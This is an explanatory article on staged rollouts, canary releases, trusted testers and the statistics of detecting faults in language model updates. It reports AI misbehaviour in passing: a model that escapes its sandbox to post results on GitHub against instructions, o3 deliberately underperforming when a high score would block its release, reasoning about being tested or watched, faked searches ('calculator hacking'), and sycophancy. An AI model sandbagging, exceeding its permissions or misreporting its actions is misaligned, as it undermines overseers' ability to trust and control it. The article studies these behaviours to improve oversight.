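# Staged rollouts, canary releases and trusted-tester phases for language model updates

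## What is a staged rollout, and what counts as an update?

In a staged rollout, developers release a change to successively larger groups of people and decide at each step whether to continue, stop or go back. Software companies have long released websites and phone apps this way. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do much the same when they update an assistant already in use. They test the new version on prepared questions, then perhaps with staff, invited outsiders or volunteers, then with a small share of ordinary users, before releasing it to everybody. If something goes wrong, they can return people to the old version, which engineers call a rollback.

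### The parts that can change

Strictly speaking, a model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Pre-training teaches the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does post-training. The company tunes a pre-trained model on examples of ideal responses, then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and how much each signal counts shapes the model's behaviour.

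An update is any change that alters what users get from a model, whether the developer makes it in the weights, the system prompt, the default settings, the routing, the product code or the serving software. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the developer puts before the conversation. Default settings control things such as how much the model reasons before it answers. Some services have a router, which decides which of several models gets a request. Product code assembles the conversation history. Serving software runs the weights on particular chips, at a particular numerical precision, often with many people's requests batched together.

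Three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, show why the definition has to be that wide. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium" to cut delays. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and the company restored the old default on April 7, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. On March 26 it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. This made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive", according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who also stressed that the models themselves were not to blame. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. Combined with other prompt changes,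 it hurt coding quality, and the company removed it four days later.

Changing the serving software can change a model's output even when the weights stay the same. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran one small open model on 500 test questions under several serving set-ups and recorded which token (a word or piece of a word) the model ranked first at the start of its answer. Compared with a high-precision reference, three set-ups in a common 16-bit number format put a different token first on 1.2% to 1.8% of questions, and a simulated 8-bit version did so on 4.4%. Running a question in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed the top token on 1.0%. In the 16-bit set-ups, these changes all fell on the 39 questions where the model's top two tokens were nearly tied, so an average score would hardly move. The study tested one model on one chip and examined only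 the first token, so the percentages are a poor guide to commercial services. But the results do show that moving the same weights to a new server can count as an update.

A single update can also combine many changes. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while it was ChatGPT's main model, and each involved new post-training. Its teams often test many minor adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate. Adjustments that look harmless alone may cause harm together, so what matters is how the combined version behaves.

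### One candidate, stage by stage

Developers differ in which stages they use. OpenAI's 2025 account lists four kinds of check before release: offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and small A/B tests. Engineers and researchers elsewhere describe further steps between and after these. Suppose a developer uses all of these checks and steps for a retrained version of an assistant already in wide use.

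Before anyone outside the company uses a candidate model, the developer runs it on a prepared set of prompts and records the scores. This is called offline evaluation. OpenAI's sets test mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model will be. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends also keeping a set of past failures, such as privacy leaks and unsafe plans, and rerunning it after every change to the model, its memory or its tools. It also recommends logging the exact version of the model, prompt and tools with each run, so that developers can trace a new fault to the change that caused it.

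Experts then talk to the candidate. At OpenAI, which informally calls this step "vibe checks", experienced model designers who know the company's Model Spec (its published statement of how its models should behave) spend significant time talking with the new version. They mostly record their own judgement. In April 2025 some of them reported that a GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the scores and user ratings looked good, and had to withdraw it days later for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

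Safety evaluations test whether the candidate model does harm, and a bad result can block the release. In 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, and it also examined answers to high-stakes questions about suicide or health. For frontier models, it checked whether a release could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it had people inside and outside the company attack the model to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. It used its measures of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. After the GPT-4o failure, the company promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch.

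The next stage is staff use, which engineers often call dogfooding. Employees work with the candidate every day, and the developer collects their complaints along with crashes and errors. Its value depends on staff running the same version customers will get. During the Claude Code trouble, Anthropic's employees used different builds from the public, which InfoQ (2026) lists among the reasons internal use did not reveal the faults. The company has since said it will require more staff to use the exact public version.

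With shadow traffic, the service copies live messages to the candidate model and records its answers, while users see only the old version's answers. Wu and Xu put this step after the offline check because real traffic has batch sizes and prompt lengths that a fixed test set lacks. The developer can compare the two versions' speed, errors and answers. The candidate's bad answers pose no risk to users, though a second system does process their messages. If the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through tools, the developer must also block the candidate's actions so that it doesn't, for example, send a real email.

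The candidate then goes to selected outsiders. Trusted testers are people or organisations that the developer chooses, or a government approves, for access before general release. Some are included for expertise the developer lacks, and the developer collects both their reports and logs of their activity. An opt-in alpha is open to users who volunteer to try an early version and report back. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o failure that it planned to add such a phase in some cases. A preview or experimental channel is open to anyone, but the developer labels the version unfinished and may change or withdraw it. Volunteers and preview users have chosen to try something new, and there is no reason to expect their requests or their tolerance for faults to match everyone else's.

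The small A/B test is different because users do not choose; the developer randomly assigns them to the old or the new version and compares the results. After its safety checks, OpenAI runs these tests with a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. A careful test also has guardrail metrics, which must not get worse if the release is to continue, however good the other results are.

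In a canary release, a small share of live traffic gets the update first, so that faults show before everyone has it. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If it goes to everyone, 20% of all requests fail, but if it goes to 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. Engineers can easily mistake 1% for background noise, so Google advises them to compare the canary directly with the rest of the service over the same period. Engineers should check a first, very small canary for obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and leave subtler measures to a larger one. Some developers add a soak period, a fixed time that an update must run at one stage before it moves on. InfoQ reports that Anthropic promised to introduce soak periods after the faults of 2026.

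In a percentage rollout, the developer then raises the new version's share in steps, watching the same measures and the load on its machines, until the version reaches general availability, when every eligible user or customer can use it. The pace varies widely. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) found in *SQR* that experiments at LinkedIn took four steps of about six days each on average. OpenAI, which had already run an A/B test, started its GPT-4o rollout on April 24, 2025 and completed it the next day. Monitoring continues after general availability, and some companies keep a few percent of users on the old version for a month or more to learn whether an early improvement lasts.

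The last step, if needed, is a rollback. In ordinary software the developer can often send users back to servers that still run the old version. OpenAI needed longer. It watched early use for two days, then late on Sunday night made an emergency change to the system prompt to soften the behaviour, which was itself an update. It began the full rollback on Monday, and this took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

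### Where the method comes from

A canary release gives a new version of software to a few users or machines first. The name comes from the caged canaries that miners carried underground because dangerous gas affects the birds before people, an idea that ACM Queue (2018) credits to the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane. Jez Humble and David Farley describe the software practice in their book *Continuous Delivery*. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's site, notes that companies had used it for some time, sometimes calling it a phased or incremental rollout, and that Facebook used several canaries, the first visible only to its employees. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, the company installed new server software on a few machines in one data centre, watched it, extended it to the whole data centre, watched again, and then installed it worldwide,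 with automatic rollback if a check failed.

Canary releases are popular, but it is less settled whether the method works for machine-learning models. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) write that researchers have done little formal study of canaries for models whose input data keep shifting. They tested a two-stage canary on 13 data streams, using conventional predictive models, not chat assistants. When retraining cost no more than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams, presumably because a canary holds back good versions as well as bad ones.

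### Three purposes

People call nearly all of these stages "testing", even though a developer may stage a release for three quite different reasons.

One purpose of a staged rollout is to measure whether the new version is better. A small group is the wrong choice for this. If a fraction *q* of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is smallest when *q* is one half and about five times as large when *q* is 5%. Someone who cared only about measurement would give the update to half of all users on the first day.

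That would be unwise because a staged rollout has a second purpose, which is to limit how many people a fault reaches. Xu and colleagues argue that the early, small steps exist for this purpose, not for deciding whether the update is good. A common mistake at LinkedIn was to leave an experiment at 5% for longer because no result was statistically significant yet. In their example, a change lowers revenue by 1%. Two weeks at 10% of users is not enough to detect the loss, but two days at 50% is. The longer trial also loses more revenue, equal to 1.4 days of the loss at full rollout (14 × 0.10) compared with 1.0 day (2 × 0.50). The larger group is better here only because the fault is mild. With a severe fault, limiting the harm to a small group is worth the less precise measurement.

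Practitioners keep canary releases and A/B tests apart to some extent. *We're Doing It Live*, by Schermann, Cito and colleagues, draws on interviews with 31 developers and release engineers and a survey of 187 more people. It distinguishes canaries, which companies use to look for regressions, from A/B tests, which they use to measure business value. It also found that many organisations relied on intuition to run their experiments, without clear guidelines or robust statistics. *Canary Release* recommends against using one trial for both purposes, because an A/B test can take days to reach statistical significance and a canary should finish in minutes or hours.

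The third purpose is to control who has a capability. If a new model is unusually good at finding security holes in software, the developer may want defenders to have it before attackers do. The developer then has to choose users by who they are, because a random 1% of users can include an attacker, and one may be enough to cause harm. None of the three reasons Xu and colleagues give for running an experiment (to measure, to reduce risk and to learn about users) covers this case. A canary can finish once enough time has passed without a fault, but restricting access to a dangerous capability makes sense for as long as the danger lasts, even if the model works perfectly. A rollback also undoes little, because people keep whatever they have already obtained from the model.

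The confusion is worst with trusted testers, because the same list can serve either purpose. A company may invite fifty security firms because they are good at finding faults, or because it does not want anyone else to have the model yet. An invitation system can also seem selective when it isn't. When Google limits daily sign-ups to a new service and lets users invite friends, it controls how many people join without vetting any of them.

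| Stage | Who meets the new version | Measures the update | Limits how many a fault reaches | Controls who has a capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | No users | Yes, on prepared prompts | Yes | No |
| Expert hands-on testing | A few specialists | By judgement | Yes | No |
| Safety evaluation | Evaluators and red teamers | Yes, for the harms it tests | Yes | Can show the need for it |
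| Staff use | Employees | Roughly | Yes | Only in passing |
| Shadow traffic | No users see its answers | Yes, mainly speed, errors and differences | Yes | No |
| Trusted testers | Chosen people or organisations | Partly, through reports | Yes | Yes, if the developer selects for it |
| Opt-in alpha | Volunteers | Partly; volunteers are not typical | Yes | No, unless the developer vets them |
| Preview channel | Anyone who chooses it | Partly | Weakly | No |
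| Small A/B test | A random sample | Yes; its main purpose | Partly | No |
| Canary | A small share of live traffic | Only for plain faults | Yes; its main purpose | No |
| Percentage rollout | A growing share | Best near one half | Less at each step | No |
| General availability | All eligible users | Through monitoring | No | Only through eligibility rules |
| Rollback | Nobody, once complete | No | Stops further exposure | Ends access, but cannot recall what people obtained |

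## What does live use reveal that offline tests cannot?

Developers try updates on small groups partly because they expect ordinary use to expose faults that their own tests missed. OpenAI has argued at length for iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems early and in steps, watching how people use them, and improving the safeguards before the next step. Its argument has changed a good deal since 2019.

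### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent passages, but published only the smallest version, which had 124 million weights. It held back the larger ones for fear that people would use them to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought the caution sensible and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI switched to what it called a "staged release", publishing larger versions over time. A version with 355 million weights came out that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

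Unlike in a modern rollout, each stage gave everybody a bigger model that OpenAI could not take back. Each stage gave the company time and some evidence about the next size up. In August OpenAI planned to publish the full model within months unless research by its partners, or malicious use of the 774-million version, changed its mind. One of those partners, at Cornell University, asked people to rate how credible the models' text seemed. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model, so the last step added little on this measure. Others had released larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

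OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and sold access to it, which let it start with few users and cut them off if necessary. It later listed starting with a small user base among its deployment strategies, citing the private betas of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) made the general argument for learning from live use. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across cognitive tasks) to arrive as a sudden leap. In that case, developers can learn safety only by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, and OpenAI said this was the thinking behind its handling of GPT-2. By 2025 it expected a series of steadily more useful systems, where developers make the next one safe by learning from the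 current one. OpenAI claimed that iterative deployment teaches developers about safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and puts useful tools in people's hands.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, Fortune (2025) reported. He argued that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder. The dispute matters for later models because anyone who wants to delay one has to justify the delay if the caution of 2019 was a mistake, but can treat it as a normal part of the method if that caution was an early success. Brundage seems to be right about the facts, since OpenAI's 2019 plan made the last step depend on what the company learned from the one before.

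By 2026 OpenAI was doing more of this learning inside the company. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI had given to employees for limited, monitored use. The model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, did more training, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. Then it restored limited access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, gives a general sequence in which developers contain a model in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) during research, test and closely monitor it during internal use, and guard against misuse and misbehaviour at scale once outsiders have it.

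This later version is easier to defend because the 2025 argument combined two conflicting aims. A developer can learn about many faults from a small group it watches closely, but society can only adapt to something that many people use.

### Why prepared tests miss faults

A bigger set of test prompts alone would not replace live evidence. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attribute the shortcomings of the usual tests to narrow coverage, unrepresentative prompts and models that can tell they are being tested. Long conversations, product features and changes in how people use the model also cause problems for these tests.

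A test set covers only the faults that somebody thought of. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. It is hard to see how anyone would have thought to test for a fault in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as though it had searched for something. OpenAI's researchers call this "calculator hacking" and had not seen it in earlier models. When GPT-5.4 was live, their automated grader found it in about 35 of every 100,000 replies.

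Prompts chosen because they are difficult can also mislead. OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and Williams and colleagues tested whether scores on it predicted which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a release. In 13 cases where the live rate changed by at least half, the difficult prompts predicted the right direction in seven, about what chance would give. A uniform sample of ordinary past conversations, answered afresh by the new model, did so in 12. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result is plausible because a new model can improve on exactly the prompts its predecessors failed and get worse elsewhere. Difficult prompts remain useful for finding out how bad the worst answers are.

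Long conversations caused the best-known early failure of this kind. On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on an OpenAI model, to people from a waiting list. Within days, testers posted conversations in which it argued with them, insulted them or made threats. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, talked to it for about two hours and published the exchange on February 16. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

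A day earlier, Microsoft had acknowledged on its Bing blog that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its intended tone. Microsoft said the likely causes were that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to mirror the user's tone. On February 17, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited people to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Users who reached the session limit had to start a new topic with a clean history. By Microsoft's count, only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns. On February 21 it raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day.

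Microsoft said that internal testing would not typically have turned up such long sessions, and that it was running the preview to find unusual cases like these. This is only partly convincing, because a tester could talk to a chatbot for two hours or write a program that does so. The preview added many people who were not following a test script, some of whom were trying to provoke the chatbot. It did expose the problem, and Microsoft had a cause and a remedy in under two weeks, although the remedy was to forbid long conversations.

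Long sessions have since become a problem for models that act as well as talk. OpenAI found that its long-running model got worse at remembering instructions as a run went on. In one internal evaluation, it was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on the public code site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then submitted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had stopped at that barrier, so a shorter test, or the same test on an older model, would not have revealed the problem.

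Some faults also depend on parts of the product that tests of the model alone leave out. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A test that starts every prompt with an empty history would miss this, as well as bugs like Claude Code's idle-session fault. Tests that use real conversations can also miss faults if their set-up differs from the live product. When Williams and colleagues used past traffic to predict calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, their estimate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to such differences.

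The way people use a model also changes over time. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before. Even a careful test set written in 2024 would have given that use too little weight. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates while a single GPT-5-series model was live. For the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than it changed from that model to the next, but for the categories that moved most, the change of model mattered more. OpenAI was adjusting system prompts over the same period, so users were not the only cause.

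A developer can close many of these gaps once it knows about them. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI turned the incidents into tests and found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. In such cases, the developer learns from live use what to test for, and can then test for it offline.

### When a model can tell it is being tested

Adding questions to an offline test does not help if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.2 on about 300,000 live ChatGPT conversations and six sets of conventional tests. Two sets tested alignment (whether the model acts as its developers and users intend), and four tested capability in mathematics, research questions or coding.

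| Measure | Live ChatGPT traffic | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked directly, labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| The model's own reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% | 0% |
| The model's own reasoning deals with how it is graded or overseen | 0.12% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84–29.06% |

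The top row shows how well a model can tell tests from live use when asked, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the live conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Recognising a mathematics benchmark probably does little harm, because the correct answer is the same whether or not the model recognises the test. The other two rows matter more for safety, since nobody prompted the model to think about testing or grading.

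This kind of reasoning can grow without anyone aiming for it. In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya reported that while the company was training o3, an earlier model, purely for capability, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. They call the wider habit of reasoning about grading or oversight "metagaming". It is rare in ordinary use, where manual reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and about 0.01% of sampled conversations in which OpenAI's staff used Codex, its coding assistant. These figures come from different models and a stricter check than the table's.

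A model that spots a test does not always behave better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a test in which the model learns that scoring too well will keep it from release. Between the late stage of capability training and the released o3, metagaming on this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On another test, which tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. However, the researchers could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had merely stopped writing down its metagaming.

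Ordinary users' requests rarely look like tests, so a model's answers to them are better evidence of how it will behave. Replaying past conversations can provide the same benefit, since the detector labelled only 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests. Live evidence is still limited, because a model can also reason about monitoring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model might act well where it expects someone to check its logs and differently where it thinks nobody will.

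### What early use leaves hidden

Rare disasters are unlikely to happen during a small trial. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it in a trial of a million conversations is about 10%, and a company that did not see it could easily take that as reassurance.

A preview that turns up no problems is decent evidence that ordinary users are not running into a fault, but much weaker evidence about misuse, because attackers choose when to act. Someone who has found a way to misuse a model has good reason to wait until there are millions of accounts, rather than act while the developer is closely watching a few thousand. OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 had an extreme form of this weakness. Malicious use of the August version might have changed the plan, but people were running that version on their own computers,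 where OpenAI could not see what they did.

Some harms take longer to appear than any rollout stage lasts. OpenAI watched the GPT-4o update for a weekend, which was long enough to notice flattery but too short for people to become dependent on a chatbot. If a change in tone makes people a little more isolated over six months, the developer will probably have replaced the model before the effect is visible. A longer soak period would help somewhat, but few companies will hold an update for half a year.

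Some harms also go unreported, because a person who gets bad advice may not know it and someone who enjoys flattery has no reason to complain. Automated monitoring catches only some of these harms. Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT traffic used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, requests from outside developers' software and any conversation with a file attached. There were good privacy and technical reasons for these exclusions, but people with something to hide or something painful to discuss may well prefer temporary chats, which the study did not cover.

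### Objections and replies

Critics say that learning from live use makes the public the test population. David Robinson made a version of this objection in October 2026, after resigning from OpenAI, where he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies need safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his claim that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures".

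OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The written rules Robinson helped draft support this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

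This reply is fair when the faults are mild and reversible. Somebody has to use an update first, and staff or volunteers can agree to it. The reply is weaker for a random A/B test, whose users did not choose the new version, and weaker still for people outside any trial. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its method on GitHub, the company quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak did no obvious damage, but it shows that a test confined to one company can affect people outside it.

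The failures Robinson cites are of this sort. In one, a swarm of agents broke into outside systems during a security test, and in another, a model got past restrictions on its internet access during training. Neither came from releasing a product to the public too early, so they don't count much against staged rollouts. They do strongly suggest that some of the danger comes before the first stage, and OpenAI has largely accepted this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

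Much of the disagreement is about whether lessons from one model apply to the next. OpenAI's 2025 argument assumes they do, though the company acknowledged at the time that what it learned from earlier models was "useful but not definitive". The long-running model fits this argument poorly, because it spent an hour getting around barriers where its predecessors had stopped. When behaviour changes that much between versions, past deployments give less reassurance and the case for testing privately first is stronger.

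Competition threatens these stages because a rival may release something better while they are under way. Robinson describes a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in December 2026 that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI also said it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, although this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories held to comparable standards.

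The pause is evidence that competitive pressure does not always decide what companies do. But the reply fails as a defence of present practice because, by its own account, being careful puts a company at a disadvantage and nothing makes its rivals be equally careful. The proposal does not explain how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI also says that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, which is a problem for any method that depends on watching what a model does.

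Developers have no real answer to the objection that nobody can recall released weights, and OpenAI doesn't claim to have one. Its 2025 document says that before sharing the weights of increasingly capable models, a developer should consider how a malicious party could feasibly modify them, including by further training. For more dangerous models, it suggests limiting access to trusted users or releasing the AI's outputs instead of the AI itself. This is sound advice, but the developer has to decide before release, with only its own tests and whatever it learned from hosted use. Publishing a small version first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, gives the developer some time and some evidence about the next size, but it helps only if the next version behaves much like a larger copy of the last.

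## How many conversations does a small test group need to detect a fault?

A small test group reveals a fault only if it has enough conversations with the new version and a person or program recognises the fault when it happens. The number of conversations needed depends mostly on how rare the fault is. A few dozen requests will show that a server is failing one time in five, but detecting a harmful answer that occurs once in 100,000 conversations can take millions.

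### How a percentage rollout runs

Developers usually assign versions by user, so that nobody switches back and forth. A common method is to turn each user's ID into a number from 0 to 999 with a function whose output looks random. To give the update to 1% of users, the developer sends those numbered 0 to 9 to the new version. To reach 5%, it adds those numbered 10 to 49, so everyone who already had the update keeps it. Google's guide to canary releases describes how, when clients can switch versions, the canary's response can change a client's next request, which then reaches the old version and changes how it behaves. In a chat this would happen constantly, because each reply becomes part of the history for the next one.

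Comparing the two versions over the same period, as Google advises, matters because time is one of the biggest sources of change. After a Monday release, a before-and-after comparison can set a working day against a weekend. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the release tool Spinnaker, advises against using all of production as the control. It recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the canary, at the same size and with the same kind and amount of traffic. Google also recommends absolute limits because some problems affect both groups, such as when a bad canary overloads a database they share.

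Google suggests choosing no more than about a dozen guardrail metrics and ranking them by how well they indicate problems that users notice. Limits on these metrics that are too loose let bad releases through, while overly tight ones cause false alarms that may lead engineers to ignore the canary. A 30-minute canary can also fail on "errors per hour" because that metric includes errors from before the canary began. In Spinnaker, engineers can mark a metric such as the error rate as critical, so that a bad result on it fails the whole canary.

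A soak period has to include the service's busiest hours, since some faults appear only under heavy load. Google advises that a canary for a slow system, such as video encoding, should last at least as long as one job. By the same logic, a canary for an agent that works for six hours must run for more than six hours. Afterward, the developer widens the rollout if every guardrail holds, reverses it if one fails, and keeps it at its current size to collect more data if the results are unclear. Developers should write these rules down before the rollout starts, while nobody has a result to defend.

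### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines in a small fraction *p* of conversations. The chance that none of *n* independent conversations contains such advice is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small and falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A developer who checks *n* conversations and finds no fault can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting no complications in their operations, for samples of more than 30.

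By this rule, 300,000 clean conversations only rule out rates above about 1 in 100,000. At 100 million conversations a day, a fault just under that limit would still happen almost 1,000 times a day. More common faults show up in much smaller samples. At the rate of GPT-5.4's "calculator hacking", about 35 in 100,000, a sample of about 8,600 replies would have had a 95% chance of containing at least one case, though somebody would still have had to recognise it. If a checker catches only half of the faults, the limit for 300,000 apparently clean conversations doubles to about 2 in 100,000.

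### Detecting a rise

For most faults the old version's rate is not zero, so the developer needs to know whether the update made them more common. Say the old version gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 2. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two versions are equally good (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the standard formula for two groups of equal size. For rates, it becomes:

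*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *n* is the number of conversations in each group, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new fault rates. The constants *a* and *b* come from the normal distribution, and *Statistical primer* lists them as 1.960 and 0.842 for 5% significance and 80% power.

- (1.960 + 0.842)² is about 7.85.
- The bracket is almost exactly 0.00001 + 0.00002 = 0.00003.
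- The squared difference is 0.00001², or 10⁻¹⁰.
- So *n* = 7.85 × 0.00003 / 10⁻¹⁰, or about 2.35 million.

The developer needs about 2.35 million conversations per group, or 4.7 million in all, and should expect about 24 faults in the old group and 47 in the new one. If the fault is ten times rarer, detecting the same doubling takes ten times as many conversations. Smaller increases also take far more conversations to detect, about 165 million per group for a 10% increase from 1 to 1.1 per 100,000.

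A guardrail only has to detect that the new version is worse. Google's canary service, as ACM Queue describes it, checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control. A one-sided test like this reduces the number needed to about 1.85 million per group, because it replaces 1.960 with 1.645. Alternatively, a developer that compares a 5% canary with the other 95% of traffic needs only about 1.6 million conversations in the canary. This comparison gives up Spinnaker's matched baseline, so a small difference might come from the servers rather than the model.

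### When the detector makes mistakes

People can't read 4.7 million conversations, so the developer has to rely on a classifier or another language model to flag the bad ones. Suppose this detector catches every real fault but also wrongly flags 0.1% of clean conversations. It flags about 0.101% of the old group and 0.102% of the new one. The difference is still 0.00001, but the bracket in the formula grows from 0.00003 to about 0.00203, so *n* = 7.85 × 0.00203 / 10⁻¹⁰, or about 160 million per group. In the old group, the detector would raise about 162,000 flags, of which only 1,600 would be real. The new group would have about 1,600 more flags, and chance alone moves that difference by several hundred.

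Missed faults also increase the number of conversations needed. If the detector catches half of the faults and raises no false alarms, the developer needs 4.7 million conversations per group. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations, the developer needs about 630 million.

More traffic doesn't help if the detector can't recognise a new kind of fault. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, point out that a language model used as a judge can share the blind spots of the model it evaluates. If an update produces plausible falsehoods that the judge also fails to detect, the flag rate won't rise however many conversations the developer collects.

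The practical way to deal with false alarms is to have people check the flagged conversations. With 2.35 million conversations per group, the detector flags about 2,400 in each. If reviewers read all of these without knowing which version wrote them, and discard the false alarms, the original sample size is enough again. A small team can read fewer than 5,000 conversations in a few days, which is much easier than collecting another 300 million.

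### Looking at the results early

The formula assumes that the developer looks at the result once, at the end, but in a real rollout engineers check a dashboard repeatedly. Each look adds another chance that a random difference will seem significant. If the two versions are equally good and an engineer tests five times at the 5% level, at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%, with twenty about 25%, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks keeps growing.

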